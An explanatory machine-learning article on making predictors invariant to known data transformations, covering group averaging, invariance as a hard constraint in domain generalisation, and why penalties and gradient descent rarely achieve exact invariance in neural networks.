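# Invariant predictors under known data transformations: invariance as a hard constraint and what it costs

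## What does it mean for a predictor to be invariant to a known transformation?

In machine learning, a predictor is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the name of the object in it. A predictor is invariant to a transformation when applying the transformation to the input never changes the output. A program that sorts galaxies by shape should give the same answer however the camera was turned. A program that estimates a molecule's energy should return the same number whichever way the molecule faces. In both cases people know the transformation before they collect any data, but making a trained predictor exactly invariant to it can be difficult.

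### Predictors, loss and risk

Most predictors in use are parametric models, which are formulas of fixed form with adjustable numbers called weights. A straight line has two weights, a slope and an intercept, and a large neural network has billions. Training means choosing the weights using examples that each pair an input x with its correct output y.

A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction against the correct output, for instance by the squared difference. The risk is the expected loss on a new example from the same source as the training data, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where X and Y are the random input and output. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning* (Elesedy, 2023) describes supervised learning as the search for a predictor with small risk. The risk cannot be computed directly because the distribution of X and Y is unknown, so training lowers the average loss on the available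 examples instead. Many predictors fit a finite set of examples about equally well but disagree elsewhere, and requiring invariance is one way to choose among them.

### Groups and orbits

A group G is a set of transformations that contains the identity (doing nothing), the combination of any two members, and, for every member, a member that undoes it. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of size |G| = 4. For example, two 90-degree rotations combine into the 180-degree rotation, and the 270-degree rotation undoes the 90-degree one. The rotations by 0, 90 and 180 degrees alone are not a group, because none of them undoes the 90-degree rotation.

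The action of a group G is a rule that sends an input x to an input gx for each g in G. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, require that the identity leaves x unchanged and that applying g1g2 has the same effect as applying g2 and then g1. The orbit of x is the set of all inputs gx, for g in G. Under quarter turns, the orbit of a photograph of a mug contains four images, while the orbit of a drawing of a plus sign contains only one because the drawing looks the same after every turn.

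A predictor f is invariant when f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in G, which means f is constant on each orbit. Equivariance is the more general property f(gx) = g f(x), where G also acts on the outputs. Invariance is the special case in which G leaves the outputs unchanged. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan should be equivariant, because the outline should rotate with the scan. Equivariant layers are also useful for building invariant neural networks, since a stack of them followed by an invariant last step is an invariant predictor.

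Reordering is the other standard example. A set has no order, but a computer stores it as a list, and a list of n items has n! orderings (3,628,800 for ten items). The sum and the maximum of the items are both invariant to reordering. Elesedy cites a theorem that every continuous invariant function of n numbers between 0 and 1 has the form f1(f2(x1) + … + f2(xn)), which applies f2 to each number, adds up the results, and applies f1 to the total. For language models, *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists cases where order should not matter: the options of a multiple-choice question, the facts in a long prompt, and the candidate solutions that a checker has to compare.

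### Averaging over the group

Group averaging turns any numerical function f into an invariant one. The averaged function is

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) · (sum of f(gx) over all g in G).

For quarter turns, this means running a classifier on all four rotated copies of an image and averaging its scores. Giving the image a quarter turn beforehand only changes the order of the copies, so the mean stays the same. For infinite groups, such as rotations by any angle, an integral that weights all rotations equally replaces the sum. For a finite group G, each prediction requires |G| evaluations of f. Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka (2026) proved in *Data Augmentation* that, for sufficiently rich classes of functions, exact invariance requires averaging over the whole group.

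Averaging is also a projection, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. If f is already invariant, every term in the sum equals f(x), so the mean is f(x). Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, use this as a test for invariance, since a function is invariant if and only if averaging leaves it unchanged.

Any function f therefore splits into f̄ + h, where f̄ is invariant and h averages to zero over each orbit. Elesedy and Zaidi illustrate this with points in the plane, where G consists of all rotations about the origin. In polar coordinates (r, θ), invariant functions depend on r alone, while a function such as r³ cos θ averages to zero around every circle centered at the origin. Averaging r² + r³ cos θ over all rotations therefore leaves r².

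The split has a further property if the distribution of inputs is itself invariant, meaning that gX has the same distribution as X for every g. In that case the remainder h is uncorrelated with every invariant function u, in the sense that E[u(X)h(X)] = 0. To see why, replace X by gX, which does not alter the expectation. Since u(gX) = u(X), the result is E[u(X)h(gX)], and this holds for every g. Taking the mean over all g puts the average of h next to u, and that average is zero. Consequently

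E[(f − u)²] = E[(f̄ − u)²] + E[h²],

which is smallest when u = f̄. So f̄ is the closest invariant function to f in mean square, and E[h²] measures how far f was from being invariant. If the distribution of inputs is not invariant, f̄ is still an invariant function, but a closer one may exist.

### Two weights and a swap

A predictor with two weights is enough to show all of this in numbers. Let f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, and let the transformation swap the two inputs. The group has two members, the identity and the swap. The output changes under the swap by

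f(x1, x2) − f(x2, x1) = (w1 − w2)(x1 − x2),

which is zero for every input only if w1 = w2. Now write w1 = s + d and w2 = s − d. The predictor becomes

f(x) = s(x1 + x2) + d(x1 − x2).

The term with s is the invariant part. The term with d changes sign under the swap, so it averages to zero over each orbit. The swap changes the output by 2d(x1 − x2), so d measures the violation of invariance.

Suppose a fit to data gives the weights (1.3, 0.7), so their mean is s = 1 and half their difference is d = 0.3. The prediction is 4.6 for the input (3, 1) and 3.4 for the swapped input (1, 3). Averaging the two predictions gives 4.0 for both inputs, the same as a predictor with weights (1, 1), so averaging keeps s and sets d to zero. In the (w1, w2) plane, the invariant predictors form the diagonal line w1 = w2, and averaging moves (1.3, 0.7) to the nearest point on that line. In *To Augment or Not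 to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) state the general rule that, for linear predictors and a group that rotates, reflects or reorders the inputs, averaging projects the weights onto the subspace of vectors that no member of the group changes.

### Symmetry of the relation, of the inputs and of the predictor

The word "symmetry" gets used for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

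The true relation between inputs and labels is symmetric under a transformation when transforming an input leaves its correct label unchanged. Labels are often noisy, so *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) treats the label as a function of the input and a random disturbance, and requires the symmetry only in the input. A relation can also be symmetric for some inputs and not for others, as Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* with handwritten digits rotated by a half turn. A 0 remains a 0, so invariance is correct there. A 6 becomes a 9, so an invariant predictor must get at least one of them wrong. An upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, so the data do not determine its label.

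The distribution of inputs is symmetric when x and gx are equally likely to occur. Lawrence and colleagues point out that baseballs appear in photographs at every angle, whereas coffee mugs are mostly upright. A mug on its side is still a mug, so the relation between input and label is symmetric even though the distribution of inputs is not. It is sometimes hard to tell whether an asymmetry lies in the relation or the distribution. Lawrence and colleagues attribute even the difference between 6 and 9 to an asymmetric distribution, arguing that an inverted handwritten 6 only resembles a 9 and that a classifier can separate them with high accuracy.

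They also devised a test for the symmetry of the inputs, which rotates a random half of a dataset and trains a small network to identify the rotated items. If the distribution is symmetric, the network can do no better than 50%. On QM9, a collection of about 133,000 small molecules, it was right 98.3% of the time, probably because the software that generated the molecules lines them up. The scalar properties that people predict from QM9 do not depend on orientation. On the handwritten digits of MNIST under quarter turns, the network reached 86.9%. The highest possible accuracy there is 87.5%, because a quarter of the "rotated" images are turned by zero degrees and are therefore unchanged.

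In the two-weight example, the relation can be symmetric without the input distribution being symmetric, and vice versa. If y = x1 + x2 but x1 is usually the larger input, only the relation is symmetric. If y = x1 − x2 and both inputs come independently from the same distribution, only the input distribution is symmetric. The input distribution also affects which invariant predictor is best. When x1 and x2 have the same mean square, the least-squares fit under the condition w1 = w2 is (1, 1), the same as averaging gives. When the mean square of x1 is twice that of x2, and the mean of their product is zero, the constrained fit is (1.1, 1.1).

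Whether a predictor is symmetric depends only on the trained function f. Neither a symmetric relation nor a symmetric input distribution guarantees it. Even if y = x1 + x2 plus noise and the two inputs follow the same distribution, a finite sample will be slightly lopsided, and the fitted coefficients will be something like (1.3, 0.7).

Larger models behave in much the same way. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained three common kinds of network on digits rotated to eight angles, leaving out only the upright pose of one digit. The networks recognised the missing pose considerably less well than ordinary test images. Sampling more angles helped, but training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that handle both text and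 images, as their providers served them in May 2026. They asked each question with its answer options, documents or images in six different orders. None of the models was invariant. The best, Gemini-Pro 3.1, gave more than one answer on 13.4% of questions. Some of this variation is ordinary randomness in text generation, but in a control on two Gemini models, repeating the same order six times produced substantially fewer changes.

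### Why want a guarantee?

One reason to require exact rather than near invariance is that a large violation may not show up in accuracy. Moskalev and colleagues compared two small networks on MNIST digits under quarter turns. The network with built-in invariance had an accuracy of 94.6%, and the one that had only seen rotated copies during training had 94.0%. Rotating the image left the first network's raw scores unchanged but changed the second's a great deal (98.6 on a squared-distance measure), although the second's final class probabilities changed much less. When the researchers gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, the learned invariance broke down after a slight change in the data, while the built-in invariance held.

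Averages can also hide the worst cases. Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, studied models that predict what a robot will observe after a command. Engineers write the same command either as a target position for each joint or as an offset from the current position. A model trained on one notation picked the correct action 53.1% of the time in that notation and 15.4% in the other. Training on both notations raised the second figure to 40.1%. But on the worst input, the similarity between the model's two predictions was only 0.78, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

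Testing also cannot establish whether a predictor is invariant when orbits are large, since nobody can try all 3,628,800 orderings of every ten-item list. An architecture that is invariant by construction does not need this testing. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an architecture as "inherently robust to any transformation included in its symmetry group", and this holds even for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Invariance can also improve accuracy if the relation being predicted has the same symmetry.

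Not everyone needs guaranteed invariance. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* that a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can learn approximate invariance to rotation, shifting and rescaling of three-dimensional shapes from a limited number of transformed copies. The invariance extended at least partly to larger transformations than those in training, but it was much weaker for transformations that distort angles. They also note that AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, dropped AlphaFold2's built-in equivariance.

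Invariance guarantees only that a predictor gives the same output for every transformed version of an input, and that output may be wrong for all of them. For example, the constant function f(x) = 0 is invariant to every transformation.

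## How is invariance written as a constraint on learning?

A constant function is invariant but useless, so training must achieve low risk as well as invariance. The standard tool is constrained optimisation, which minimises one quantity subject to conditions that the solution must satisfy. In the two-weight example, the problem is to minimise the risk over w1 and w2 subject to w1 = w2. This condition is a hard constraint, meaning that the trained predictor must meet it exactly. The alternative is to add a term to the loss that favours invariance, so that training can trade invariance off against accuracy.

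### Training on a few hospitals

In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) derived a constraint of this kind from a practical problem. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a classifier that recognises cancerous cells in one hospital's images may fail on another's. The developers have training images from a few hospitals but want a classifier that works at every hospital, including those that supplied none.

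Let e stand for the condition under which someone records an input, such as the hospital, the camera or the lighting, and let Xᵉ and Yᵉ be the random input and label under that condition. The goal is to find the predictor whose worst risk over all conditions is as small as possible:

minimise over f: the maximum over e of E[ℓ(f(Xᵉ), Yᵉ)].

No method can do this without further assumptions, since a new hospital's images could differ from the others in any way. Robey and colleagues make two assumptions.

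The first assumption is that conditions differ only through a transformation model T(x, e), a function that returns input x as it would appear under condition e. (They write it G(x, e).) The underlying input X is not observed directly, and the input observed under condition e, Xᵉ, has the same distribution as T(X, e). For tissue images, x is the cells, and T adds the colours and lighting of hospital e.

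The second assumption is that labels do not depend on the condition:

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(Yᵉ = y | Xᵉ = T(x, e)).

A cell is cancerous or not, whichever dye the hospital uses.

Some datasets break these assumptions. In ColoredMNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, a digit's colour depends on its label, and the strength of that dependence differs between conditions. T(x, e) does not take the label as an input, so it cannot produce such colours. The method of Robey and colleagues still did well on ColoredMNIST, but their derivation does not cover it.

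In *Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the same worst-case problem to networks of linked items, such as the users of a social network. Both the items' attributes and the links between them can vary between conditions. Their version of T acts on a numerical summary of each item and its surrounding links, and they again assume that labels depend on that summary in the same way in every condition.

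### From the worst case to a constraint

Robey and colleagues call a predictor invariant if f(x) = f(T(x, e)) for every condition e and almost every x, meaning the exceptions have total probability zero. Considering only invariant predictors makes the worst-case problem much simpler, in three steps.

1. Rewrite the risk under condition e in terms of the underlying input. By the first assumption, drawing an image at hospital e amounts to drawing x and applying T. By the second, the label has the same probabilities as it would for x itself. The risk is therefore E[ℓ(f(T(X, e)), Y)].
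2. Use invariance. Since f(T(X, e)) = f(X), the risk is E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the ordinary risk R(f).
3. Drop the maximum. R(f) does not contain e, so every condition has the same risk, and the largest of these is R(f).

What remains is the problem

minimise R(f) subject to f(x) = f(T(x, e)) for every e and almost every x.

The objective no longer includes a search for the worst hospital; an equation for each condition replaces it. Robey and colleagues then relax these equations to hold within a small tolerance before training.

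### What the restriction can cost

This derivation begins by restricting the choice to invariant predictors. The original problem allowed any predictor, and the best one might not be invariant.

Suppose x is a whole number from 1 to 100, each equally likely, and the label says whether x is above 50. One instrument reports x correctly, and another reports x + 1. Both assumptions hold. The rule "answer yes if the reading is above 50" makes no errors with the first instrument and errs only at x = 50 with the second, which is 1% of the time. An invariant predictor must treat 1 like 2, 2 like 3, and so on up to 101, so it gives the same answer for every reading and is wrong half the time. Shifts that are harmless one at a time add up to a shift that changes the label. The same thing can happen with digits if T tilts them by up to ten degrees and the data contain digits at every angle, because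 a chain of small tilts leads from a 6 to a 9.

If the conditions are the members of a finite group G, so that T(x, g) = gx, the restriction costs nothing under a convex loss such as squared error. To see this, take any predictor f and its group average f̄. Then

max over g of E[ℓ(f(gX), Y)] ≥ mean over g of E[ℓ(f(gX), Y)] ≥ E[ℓ(f̄(X), Y)].

The first inequality holds because the largest risk is at least the mean risk. The second holds because, for a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average of the losses. Since f̄ is invariant, its risk is the same in every condition, so its worst case is no worse than that of f. But the argument requires the averaged predictor to be among the allowed ones, which is not guaranteed for a neural network of fixed size.

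The restriction also doesn't worsen the best achievable performance if one can always recover x from T(x, e) without knowing e, and one of the conditions leaves inputs unchanged. A predictor can then recover x and apply the best possible rule to it. This predictor is invariant, and in every condition it does as well as the best predictor does on unchanged inputs. In the instrument example, x can't always be recovered, because a reading of 51 could come from an x of either 50 or 51.

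### Infinitely many constraints

Robey and colleagues call their problem semi-infinite because it has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. The unknowns are the neural network's weights. Invariance requires an equation to hold for every e, and there are infinitely many of these equations because a condition such as brightness can take any value in a range.

When the transformations form a group G, it is enough to impose invariance for a set of generators, which are members of G whose combinations produce all the rest. If f(ax) = f(x) and f(bx) = f(x) for every x, then f(abx) = f(bx) = f(x), so f is also invariant to the combination ab. For example, the 90-degree rotation generates all the quarter turns. Every reordering of a list can be built from two reorderings, one that swaps the first two items and one that moves every item along by one place, with the last item going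 to the front.

For linear predictors, these conditions are linear equations in the weights. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) gives the equation for a group with one generator as W(I − P) = 0, where W is the weight matrix, I is the identity matrix and P is the matrix for the generating transformation. When P swaps two inputs, the equation reduces to w1 − w2 = 0, the condition from the two-weight example.

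Infinite groups, such as rotations by any angle, may have no finite set of generators. For continuous groups like this one, one can require that the output not change under an infinitesimal transformation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes how this replaces infinitely many conditions with a single differential equation. For rotations of the plane about the origin, the equation is ∂f/∂θ = 0, which means f depends only on the radius.

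Another option is to pick a few members of the group at random. For rotations in the plane, a random angle is almost certainly not a rational fraction of a full turn, so repeating that one rotation eventually comes arbitrarily close to every other rotation. A continuous function that is invariant to it is therefore invariant to all of them. Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, proved a much more general result for kernel regression, a method that fits a weighted combination of fixed functions. With high probability, a small random sample of group members is enough to produce an exactly invariant fit, even when the group is infinite.

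These shortcuts rely on combining transformations. They don't apply to a general T(x, e), because blurring an image and then darkening it, for example, may not correspond to any single condition e.

### When T is not a group, or not quite right

Robey and colleagues require invariance only at inputs that can occur, whereas the usual definition for groups requires it at every x. The difference matters little when T comes from a group, because f must then be constant on the whole orbit of any x that can occur. The only orbits left unconstrained are those that contain no such x.

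If the transformations do not form a group, averaging predictions over the transformed copies of an input may not give an invariant predictor. For example, if T blurs an image by various amounts, the copies of an already blurred image are blurred twice, so their average prediction differs from the one for the original image.

A transformation that cannot be undone also removes information. Suppose T turns colour photographs grey. Photographs of a red tomato and a green tomato of the same shape become the same grey picture, so an invariant predictor must give the same output for both. This is harmless if the second assumption is true, because both colour photographs must then have the same label probabilities as the grey picture. If the task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, the assumption is false, and an invariant predictor cannot use colour, which is the best clue.

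Often T has no known formula, unlike the rotation of a digit. The difference between two hospitals' slides is one example. Robey and colleagues therefore learned T from the training images with two neural networks. One splits an image into its content x and a code for the condition e. The other builds an image from x and a new, randomly drawn code. The result is meant to show the same cells in another style. They warn that such a model will not capture everything that varies in hospitals outside the training data.

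Now suppose that f is exactly invariant to a learned model T̂, while the true transformation is T. Then f(x) = f(T̂(x, e)), and so

f(T(x, e)) − f(x) = f(T(x, e)) − f(T̂(x, e)).

The remaining violation depends on how far T̂ is from T. If f's output changes by at most K times as much as its input, the violation is at most K times the distance between the images that T̂ and T produce. A classifier can therefore satisfy the constraint perfectly in training and still give answers that change from one real hospital to another. If T̂ never produces a certain stain, the constraint does not cover that stain. If T̂ distorts the cells as well as recolouring them, the constraint may force f to give the same answer for a healthy cell and a cancerous one.

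### Equal loss instead of equal output

So far the constraint has compared outputs. Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro (2022), in *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning*, compare losses instead, and ask that

ℓ(f(x), y) = ℓ(f(gx), y) for every transformation g.

They argue that this ignores changes in the output that make no difference to the quality of the prediction.

Equal outputs for x and gx always give equal losses, but the converse is not always true. If the correct value is 4 and a predictor returns 3 for x and 5 for gx, the squared error is 1 both times. Similarly, a classifier that mistakes a horse for a cat in one orientation and for a dog in another is wrong both times, but its outputs differ. For squared error, the two requirements are equivalent if the same x can occur with two different labels and the losses match for both. Outputs of 3 and 5, for example,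 would have different losses for any label other than 4.

Hounie and colleagues measure violation as the largest change in loss over all g, averaged over the data. They bound this by the ordinary risk plus the average worst-case loss on transformed inputs, then require the second term to stay below a limit ε. If the set of transformations includes the identity, this keeps the violation below ε, because the original and transformed losses both lie between zero and the worst case. But the constraint also requires accuracy on transformed inputs, so an invariant predictor with large errors fails it. It has no useful exact form, because setting ε to zero would require perfect predictions, which are impossible when labels are noisy.

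Teo, Globerson and colleagues used worst-case loss for this purpose much earlier, in *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007). They took the loss on each training example to be the largest over all transformations and wrong labels, and minimised the average. For kernel methods, the loss for a fixed transformation and label is a linear function of the weights. The maximum of linear functions is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With infinitely many transformations, this is also a semi-infinite problem, which they solved approximately by repeatedly finding the worst transformation and adding it to a list.

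Their transformations did not have to form a group, and which ones were allowed could depend on the example. A left-right reflection is acceptable for a 0 or an 8 but not for a 2. A spam filter should treat "V1agra" like "Viagra", but enough such edits turn the word into "diagram". A worst-case loss can respect these limits because it considers only the allowed transformations of each training example, whereas under the equation f(x) = f(T(x, e)) small changes can chain together, as in the instrument example.

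### Constraints on the parameters

The third approach places the constraint on numbers inside the network. Manolache, Chamon and Niepert (2025), in *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization*, build layer i as the sum of an equivariant layer and an unconstrained one:

layer i = (equivariant part) + a_i × (unconstrained part).

The learning problem is to minimise the risk subject to the loosening coefficient a_i being zero for every layer i. A network with 20 such layers has 20 constraints, and none of them involves an input or a transformation, so they can be checked by reading 20 numbers. Manolache and colleagues also proved, under mild conditions on the layers, that the violation at the output shrinks to zero as the largest coefficient does, which is useful because they allow nonzero coefficients during training.

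If every coefficient is zero, the network is a stack of equivariant layers, and it is invariant if G leaves the final output unchanged. The three forms of the requirement therefore line up in order of strength:

every a_i = 0 ⇒ f(gx) = f(x) ⇒ equal loss on x and gx.

The converse of the first implication is also false. If v1 = v2, the predictor s(x1 + x2) + a(v1·x1 + v2·x2), where a is the loosening coefficient, is invariant to swapping the inputs for every value of a.

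More generally, a network can be invariant even though its layers are not equivariant. Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a tiny example in which the first layer keeps x1 and discards x2, and the second multiplies the result by zero. The output is always zero, so swapping the inputs never changes it, but the first layer is not equivariant to the swap. In a more realistic case they describe, an important feature appears in several orientations in every image, so a network can be invariant on the data by detecting only one of them. A small network may do better this way than by using neurons to detect every orientation.

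Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved a partial converse. It applies when the function a network computes determines its weights, ignoring inactive or redundant neurons and harmless changes such as reordering the neurons. If such a network is equivariant, its layers must also be equivariant, for some action of G on the values passed between them. Mathematicians have established the condition for several kinds of network, including those with sigmoid or tanh activations, but it remains open for the widely used ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Even where the theorem applies, the loosening coefficients need not be zero, because the designer of a loosened network chooses in advance how G acts on each layer, and training may arrive at a different action that works just as well.

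## Why is the exact constraint hard to satisfy in a parametric model?

In the two-weight example, the single equation w1 = w2 makes the predictor invariant. An ordinary neural network has no equation this simple, because its weights affect the output jointly, through many layers. People train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This rarely produces an exactly invariant predictor, for reasons that involve the data, the architecture and the penalty.

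### A finite sample cannot check every equation

Invariance is one equation, f(gx) = f(x), for every pair of x and g, but training can evaluate these equations only on the inputs it has. For a linear predictor that is enough. If swapping the inputs (3, 1) leaves the output unchanged, then w1 = w2. A flexible model can satisfy the equation on every training example and violate it elsewhere. Consider

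f(x) = x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)·p(x),

where p is zero at each training input and its swapped copy, and positive everywhere else. Swapping the inputs never changes the output on the training set, but it does for every other input with x1 ≠ x2. Robey and colleagues add that when most hospitals have supplied no images, it may be impossible to evaluate whether a predictor is invariant at all.

Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026), in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, measured this gap for a different requirement, that a function of one variable never decreases, which must also hold at infinitely many points. They fitted a small network to 100 noisy observations, penalised negative slopes at 200 points, then checked the slope at 10,000 points. Only 2 of 100 runs had no violations. The violations were small and affected 0.6% of the points on average. A network whose architecture rules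 out negative slopes had no violations in any of its 100 runs and also fitted the data slightly better. With a type of network that can oscillate faster, the penalty fell to zero at the 200 points while violations remained between them.

More input dimensions make the gap worse, because a fixed number of points covers the space more thinly, and even an MNIST image has 784 inputs. In a similar test of convexity with 10,000 new points at every training step, the penalty failed in every run with two inputs, and the worst violation was about ten times larger with three.

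### Invariant weights form a thin set

Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth (2023), in *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks*, treat all the weights of a network as one point in a high-dimensional space. The weights that make every layer equivariant form a flat subspace, like the line w1 = w2 in the plane. For example, a 3 × 3 image filter is symmetric under quarter turns only if its four corner weights are equal and its four edge weights are equal, which leaves three free numbers out of nine. Randomly chosen starting weights have zero probability of lying in such a subspace, and fitting noisy data moves the weights away from it, which is why the least-squares fit was (1.3, 0.7).

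Training can instead start inside the subspace. Nordenfors and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on the architecture, the weights then stay there if every training step is infinitesimally small and uses the loss averaged over all transformed copies of the data. In the two-weight example, the averaged loss doesn't change when w1 and w2 trade values, so at w1 = w2 the two weights have the same gradient and move together. But a point that is stable when training moves only within the subspace can be unstable when the weights are free to leave it. A small disturbance, such as using a random sample of the transformations, can then push the weights out of the subspace permanently.

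### Sometimes only constant functions qualify

With an unsuitable architecture, the exact constraint can rule out every useful predictor. Suppose a ReLU network takes the coordinates of a point x in the plane and must be invariant to all rotations about the origin. The network divides the plane into finitely many regions and computes a linear function a·x + b in each. Invariance requires the output to stay the same as x moves along any circle centered at the origin. Within a region, this is possible only if a = 0, so the network is constant on each region and, because it is continuous, constant everywhere.

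The same network can be nearly invariant and still useful. For example, it can compute the largest of a point's projections onto 16 evenly spaced directions, which is always between 98% and 100% of the point's distance from the origin. Adding directions reduces the violation of invariance but never removes it.

In *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem about stacks of equivariant layers whose activation acts on each number separately, as ReLU does. It implies that if G contains all rotations, the values inside the network must stay fixed when the input rotates. A linear layer that turns raw three-dimensional coordinates into fixed values must ignore the coordinates, because its output is the same for every rotated copy of the input and those copies average to zero. Bökman and Kahl found a similar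 restriction for two-layer ReLU networks without assuming that the layers are equivariant. They showed that in the invariant case, G can only permute the hidden values.

Quarter turns of an image are compatible with ReLU because they only move pixel values around, and ReLU applies the same function to every pixel. For rotations by arbitrary angles, designers use other activations, or give the network quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances.

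### Gradient descent can end in the wrong place

The invariant weights of a linear predictor form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Adding one more weight is enough to break this. Let

f(x) = v(u1·x1 + u2·x2).

The outputs before and after swapping the inputs differ by v(u1 − u2)(x1 − x2), so f is invariant if u1 = u2 or v = 0. The weights v = 0, u = (1, 0) and v = 2, u = (1, 1) both satisfy this condition. Their midpoint, v = 1, u = (1, 0.5), gives x1 + 0.5·x2, which is not invariant. Every predictor with v = 0 always outputs zero, so it is useless.

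Suppose gradient descent with very small steps minimises only the violation v²(u1 − u2)². Starting from v = 1 and u = (1.3, 0.7), the weights end at u = (1, 1) and v ≈ 0.91. The predictor is then invariant, but its output has shrunk by 9%. Starting from v = 0.3 and the same u, the weights end at v = 0. The quantity 2v² − (u1 − u2)² stays constant during the descent, and its sign determines the outcome. If it is positive, v cannot reach zero, and if it is negative, u1 and u2 cannot become equal.

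Training a deep network may not produce an invariant predictor. Robey and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot guarantee that a constraint holds in such models. Increasing the penalty weight without limit doesn't guarantee it either. A theorem in *Model compression as constrained optimization, with application to neural nets. Part I* (2017) allows the network's weights to converge to a point where the squared violation is positive but has zero slope. *Symmetry-Informed Causal Partial Identification* (Akbar, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), which uses invariance to narrow estimates of causal effects, describes optimising non-convex invariance constraints as computationally demanding and "notoriously unstable". It offers a second method that transforms the data and leaves the optimiser unchanged.

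Non-convexity also makes it hard to aim for a particular level of violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which x is an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, the loss is cos x, and sin x must not exceed a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the best choice is 30 degrees. But cos x + λ sin x is smallest at 90 degrees when λ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 degrees when λ is above 1, which is needlessly strict. No value of λ gives 30 degrees. (The criticism concerns fixed weights on the constrained quantity itself. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the excess over the limit.)

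If the limit in this example were zero, any λ above 1 would give the right answer, because sin x has a positive slope at zero. The usual measures of invariance violation have zero slope there, which causes a problem even when everything is convex.

### A smooth penalty stops short

Suppose the two inputs have mean square 1 and their product averages zero, and the least-squares weights are (1.3, 0.7). In terms of s and d, the loss is then 2(s − 1)² + 2(d − 0.3)², plus a constant. The penalty λ(w1 − w2)² equals 4λd², so s = 1 is best whatever λ is, and d minimises

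2(d − 0.3)² + 4λd².

Setting the derivative to zero gives d = 0.3/(1 + 2λ). So d is 0.1 for λ = 1, 0.014 for λ = 10 and 0.0015 for λ = 100, and is positive for every finite λ.

At d = 0, the loss pulls d towards 0.3 with a slope of 1.2, but the penalty's slope, 8λd, is zero however large λ is, so the penalty cannot hold d there. The same is true of any smooth measure of violation in any model, because a violation cannot be negative, so where it is zero it is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. At an exactly invariant set of weights, only the gradient of the loss remains, and unless that is also zero, the next training step moves the weights away.

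A very large λ brings d close to zero but slows training. With λ = 100, the objective curves 201 times as sharply along d as along s. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the sharp direction, so it needs roughly 200 times as many steps for s to converge. The usual remedy is to solve a sequence of problems with increasing λ. *Implementing a smooth exact penalty function for equality-constrained nonlinear optimization* (2019) explains that the constraint still holds only in the limit.

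The exception is when training averages the loss over the whole group. The d term then becomes 2d² plus a constant, because the average of (d − 0.3)² and (−d − 0.3)² is d² + 0.09. This removes the pull towards 0.3, so d = 0 is optimal without any penalty. In a deep network, the averaged loss also has no slope away from the equivariant subspace, but it may curve downwards, as on the ridge. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, proved that a smooth penalty on the squared distance of the weights from the subspace can overcome this curvature with a finite λ. Under some conditions on the loss and the architecture, a large enough λ makes that distance shrink to zero exponentially fast.

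They tested this on MNIST with small image networks that started close to symmetric weights, using random quarter turns instead of the full average. With λ = 1, the networks trained on rotated images stayed close to the subspace, while those trained only on the original images drifted considerably. With λ = 0.0001, the networks trained on rotated images drifted too.

### A sharp penalty works on paper

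The penalty λ|w1 − w2| equals 2λ|d|, which has a kink at zero instead of a flat bottom, so it pushes d towards zero with a slope of 2λ no matter how small d is. When λ ≥ 0.6, this slope is at least 1.2, which is enough to offset the pull of the loss, and d is exactly zero. For smaller λ, d = 0.3 − λ/2.

| λ | d with penalty λ(w1 − w2)² | d with penalty λ\|w1 − w2\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
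| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0 |

This is hard to transfer to a deep network. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't settle at a kink. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, a value of d just above zero moves down by 0.008, and a value just below zero moves up by 0.032, so d keeps crossing zero unless the steps shrink. With two weights, one can set d to zero whenever a step would cross it. In a deep network the violation depends on all the weights at once, so there is no single number to reset. Optimisation methods designed for kinks exist, but they typically converge more slowly. The threshold is also unknown in advance, since the 0.6 came from the slope of the loss at the constrained solution, which is known only after training. Even a penalty that works perfectly covers only the inputs on which someone evaluates it.

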